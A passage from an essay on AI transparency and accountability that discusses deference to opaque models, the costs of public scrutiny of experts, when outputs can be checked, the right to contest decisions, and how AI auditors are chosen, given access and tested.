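Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that people could sometimes defer to an opaque AI system itself, as they already defer to human experts. Patients can't follow most of a doctor's reasoning, but they trust the doctor because medical boards certify competent doctors and can withdraw their licences. Ross thinks people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system deserves trust, so another reliable sign could replace it.

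The philosopher John Hardwig described in 1985 when a layperson has good reason to defer to an expert. Ross adapts his conditions to AI. For decisions that could seriously affect people's welfare, an opaque model might be acceptable if all of these are true:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required.
- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Experts can't give a satisfactory explanation of the opaque model in the time available.

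The benefits must also outweigh both the cost of failure and the cost of leaving the task undone.

These conditions are stricter than the comparison with doctors suggests, and Ross expects them to rule out many systems already in use. COMPAS fails because three simple rules predict arrests about as well. Forecasts of extreme weather or threats to the food supply have a better chance of passing, because the task is enormous and many people could die if a warning is missed.

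The comparison with medicine is weakest on certification. Medical boards have earned trust over generations, and Ross admits that AI has nothing equivalent. One suggestion is to measure a model's experience in epochs, the number of times it has gone through its training data. This is unconvincing, because a doctor's years of practice count for showing how patients fared, but a model can go through the same records a thousand times without seeing a new case.

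Another suggestion is to build several opaque models with different designs and data, and rely on them when they agree. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. A welfare office would find it hard to get independent models, because the training data for all of them would probably come from its own past investigations.

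Comparisons with human experts also raise the question of whether people demand more of machines than of each other. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than is normal or necessary. We can't inspect a judge's brain either. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard may exist but is appropriate.

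Amsterdam's experience gives Zerilli and colleagues some support, because the city dropped its model over possible bias but went back to relying on biased caseworkers. However, a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every case, while different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. People can also question a human. Walmsley points out that some US defendants could not cross-examine COMPAS as they could a human witness. It seems reasonable to expect the same accuracy and fairness from models and caseworkers but to check them differently, by running controlled tests on models and asking caseworkers for their reasons.

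### How public scrutiny can distort expert work

If experts check AI systems for the public, the public may want to see how they reach their conclusions. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 BBC lectures that this kind of openness can make people less honest. People who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", and head teachers, for instance, may write bland, useless references.

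Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that scrutiny can change what experts do as well as what they write. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill but be unable to give reasons that a layperson could assess. If she can act only on reasons that outsiders understand, she has to work like a beginner. Experts may invent acceptable reasons when scrutiny is light. Closer scrutiny leads them to avoid actions they can't justify publicly, and eventually they may adopt the public's measure of success as their own goal.

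Nguyen's examples mostly involve simple public scores. For years Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, based its ratings heavily on how little each charity spent on administration. Donors could easily understand this measure, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to do their work properly. The US State Department rated other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict and looked worse.

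This is a strong argument against judging experts by crude numbers, but a weaker one against technical transparency. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't have to justify anything in terms laypeople understand. The danger is greater for AI auditors. If the public judged them by the number of faults they reported, auditors would have a reason to collect trivial faults instead of spending months on a serious one. Companies face a similar temptation to publish documents for the sake of points on a transparency index.

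Experts can be biased, careless or corrupt, and Nguyen doesn't conclude that people should simply trust them. Nguyen describes a real conflict between two goods, where more of one means less of the other and the right balance depends on how much harm dishonest experts could do.

Nguyen also argues that some reasons make full sense only to people who share an experience, such as living under a particular form of oppression. Outsiders who demand a justification from such a group may not recognise a good one. Nguyen makes this point to defend communities from scrutiny, but it is also a reason not to leave oversight entirely to technical experts. The benefit recipients on Amsterdam's Participation Council knew what it is like to depend on the city's decisions, which an engineer could not have learned from the model.

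### When people can check the answer themselves

Sometimes people don't need an expert to look inside a system, because they can check its answers. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes four kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Example | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A classification with an independent test | A mole is cancerous | Yes, with a biopsy |
| A move in a game | A surprising move in chess | To some extent, by seeing who wins |
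| A choice of the best | A candidate for a job | No, because a rejected candidate might have done better |
| Generated text or images | A poem | Only the factual claims |

Robbins grants that explanations a separate program produces after the fact, such as the SHAP charts that confused some data scientists, can help researchers. If a program detects skin cancer from an unexpected feature of moles, doctors can investigate that feature. But he argues that such explanations have no ethical value. People who can check the answer don't need the explanation. If they can't check it, they need to know whether the system's reasons were acceptable. Using an explanation to find out means "placing an opaque process on top of an opaque process", because nobody can check the explanation against the system's actual reasons.

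Biopsies won't reveal all of the program's mistakes, because doctors perform them on moles that seem dangerous. If the program labels a melanoma harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and nobody will discover the mistake until the cancer has spread. A doctor who doubts a reassuring answer has good reason to ask what it was based on. Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn whether the people they accepted repay but not whether the people they refused would have repaid.

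Robbins is also too pessimistic about testing explanations. In the *Pando* experiments, where researchers knew the models' rules, some methods failed, as he would expect, but others helped. Anyone with black-box access can also test a counterfactual explanation. If a lender states that it would have accepted an applicant without her two house moves, an auditor can remove the moves and run the model again. If the applicant never moved, she can correct her record, which surely has some ethical value. Robbins's argument works better against charts meant to show how much each input mattered. He proposes avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the reasons, which is close to Rudin's position.

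### The right to challenge a decision

Contestability is supposed to protect people when neither they nor the experts understand a system. Walmsley argues that a person doesn't have to know how a system reached a decision to challenge it as wrong or unfair. He describes three ways to build this in:

- A human reviews the system's recommendations, and treats them as one piece of evidence among several.
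- Developers ask users during development whether the system's decisions seem accurate and fair, and adjust it.
- The system learns from successful challenges, much as Spotify learns from the songs that a listener rejects.

Walmsley warns that human review takes time and can introduce the reviewer's own biases. Learning from challenges would also be harder for COMPAS than for Spotify, because listeners and Spotify both want better recommendations, whereas a defendant wants a low risk score whether or not it is accurate. Walmsley therefore suggests that COMPAS should learn from how often parole boards override it rather than directly from defendants' complaints.

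Some challenges succeed without an explanation. The credit agency improved the Austrian electricity customer's score after he complained, for example. The Algorithm Audit committee, however, thought that people in Rotterdam could hardly object to a decision the city couldn't explain. Both can be true, because a person can point out an error in her record without knowing the formula but needs a description of the formula to argue that it is unfair.

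A system that learns from challenges could also create a new bias. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two districts, and 40 people challenge the decision in one district but only 10 do in the other. Even if every challenge succeeds, the system receives four times as many corrections from the first district and will probably improve more for people there. People with little time, money or confidence would benefit least. An expert who tested a random sample of decisions would find the errors in both districts.

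### Who chooses the experts, and who checks them

The main objection to relying on experts is that they may not deserve the public's trust. They need to be independent of the organization they examine and have enough access to find its mistakes, and someone has to be able to tell when the experts are wrong.

An auditor hired by a company has a reason to keep the company happy, and the company can limit what the auditor looks at. Brookings' *Auditing Employment Algorithms for Discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that audits will not produce accountability on their own. Government experts have conflicts of interest too. Nguyen describes how regulators can start to serve an industry because they hope for a well-paid job there later. Appointing regulators still leaves the public to decide whether to trust them.

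No single method of choosing experts avoids this, but some are better than letting the company choose. In CK's dispute over her credit score, a court appointed the expert. In the EU, researchers can request data from large platforms after passing an official vetting. Journalists appoint themselves, so they are independent but have no right to the material. If several bodies can appoint experts, a company would have to influence every one of those bodies to hide a serious fault.

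Experts also disagree about how much access they need. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box access. With the weights, auditors can search for weaknesses more efficiently, examine the internal computation and retrain the model to see what it might be able to do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, data and code that show how the developer built and tested the model.

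In the experiments with AI agents as auditors, searching the training data often helped more than reading activations, so the results support the request for data more clearly than the request for weights. But the experiments tested only some uses of the weights. Auditors can also use them to retrain a model, which may reveal dangerous abilities that it doesn't show in conversation.

Some current proposals would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could get everything that Casper and colleagues ask for. They could study a model before its release and talk to the engineers who know its weak points. But they would depend on the company's staff for much of their information, and outside researchers could not use the confidential material they saw to check their conclusions. The public would therefore have less evidence about whether these better-informed experts were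 right.

Commitments could help a little here. A company could publish a commitment to the exact version that the evaluators approved. If it later released a different version, a court could find out by checking the release against the commitment. The evaluators could also commit to their full report on the day they finish it and publish it once its confidential parts are no longer sensitive, so that neither they nor the government could rewrite it in the meantime.

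Laypeople still have to decide whom to believe. Nguyen points out that some kinds of expertise have a litmus test, a result that anyone can recognize as a success. For example, people can see that a bridge is still standing without understanding engineering. Other fields have no such test, or laypeople choose a bad one. Many people think a wine expert must be able to tell red from white by taste, but this is a bad test because some white wines are heavy and some red ones are light. Nguyen also describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's indirect method. People can trust bridge-builders because of their bridges, then trust the materials scientists on whom the bridge-builders rely, and so on to fields they could never judge directly.

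Someone could test AI auditors by planting known faults in a system and counting how many they find, as researchers did with the data scientists who noticed an average of 2.5 faults out of six. A layperson could understand the result without knowing anything about the tools. Someone independent would have to plant the faults and keep them secret, and different auditors would have to face the same ones. An auditor who missed most of the planted faults would clearly have failed. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so an auditor who found them all could still miss a natural fault that matters.
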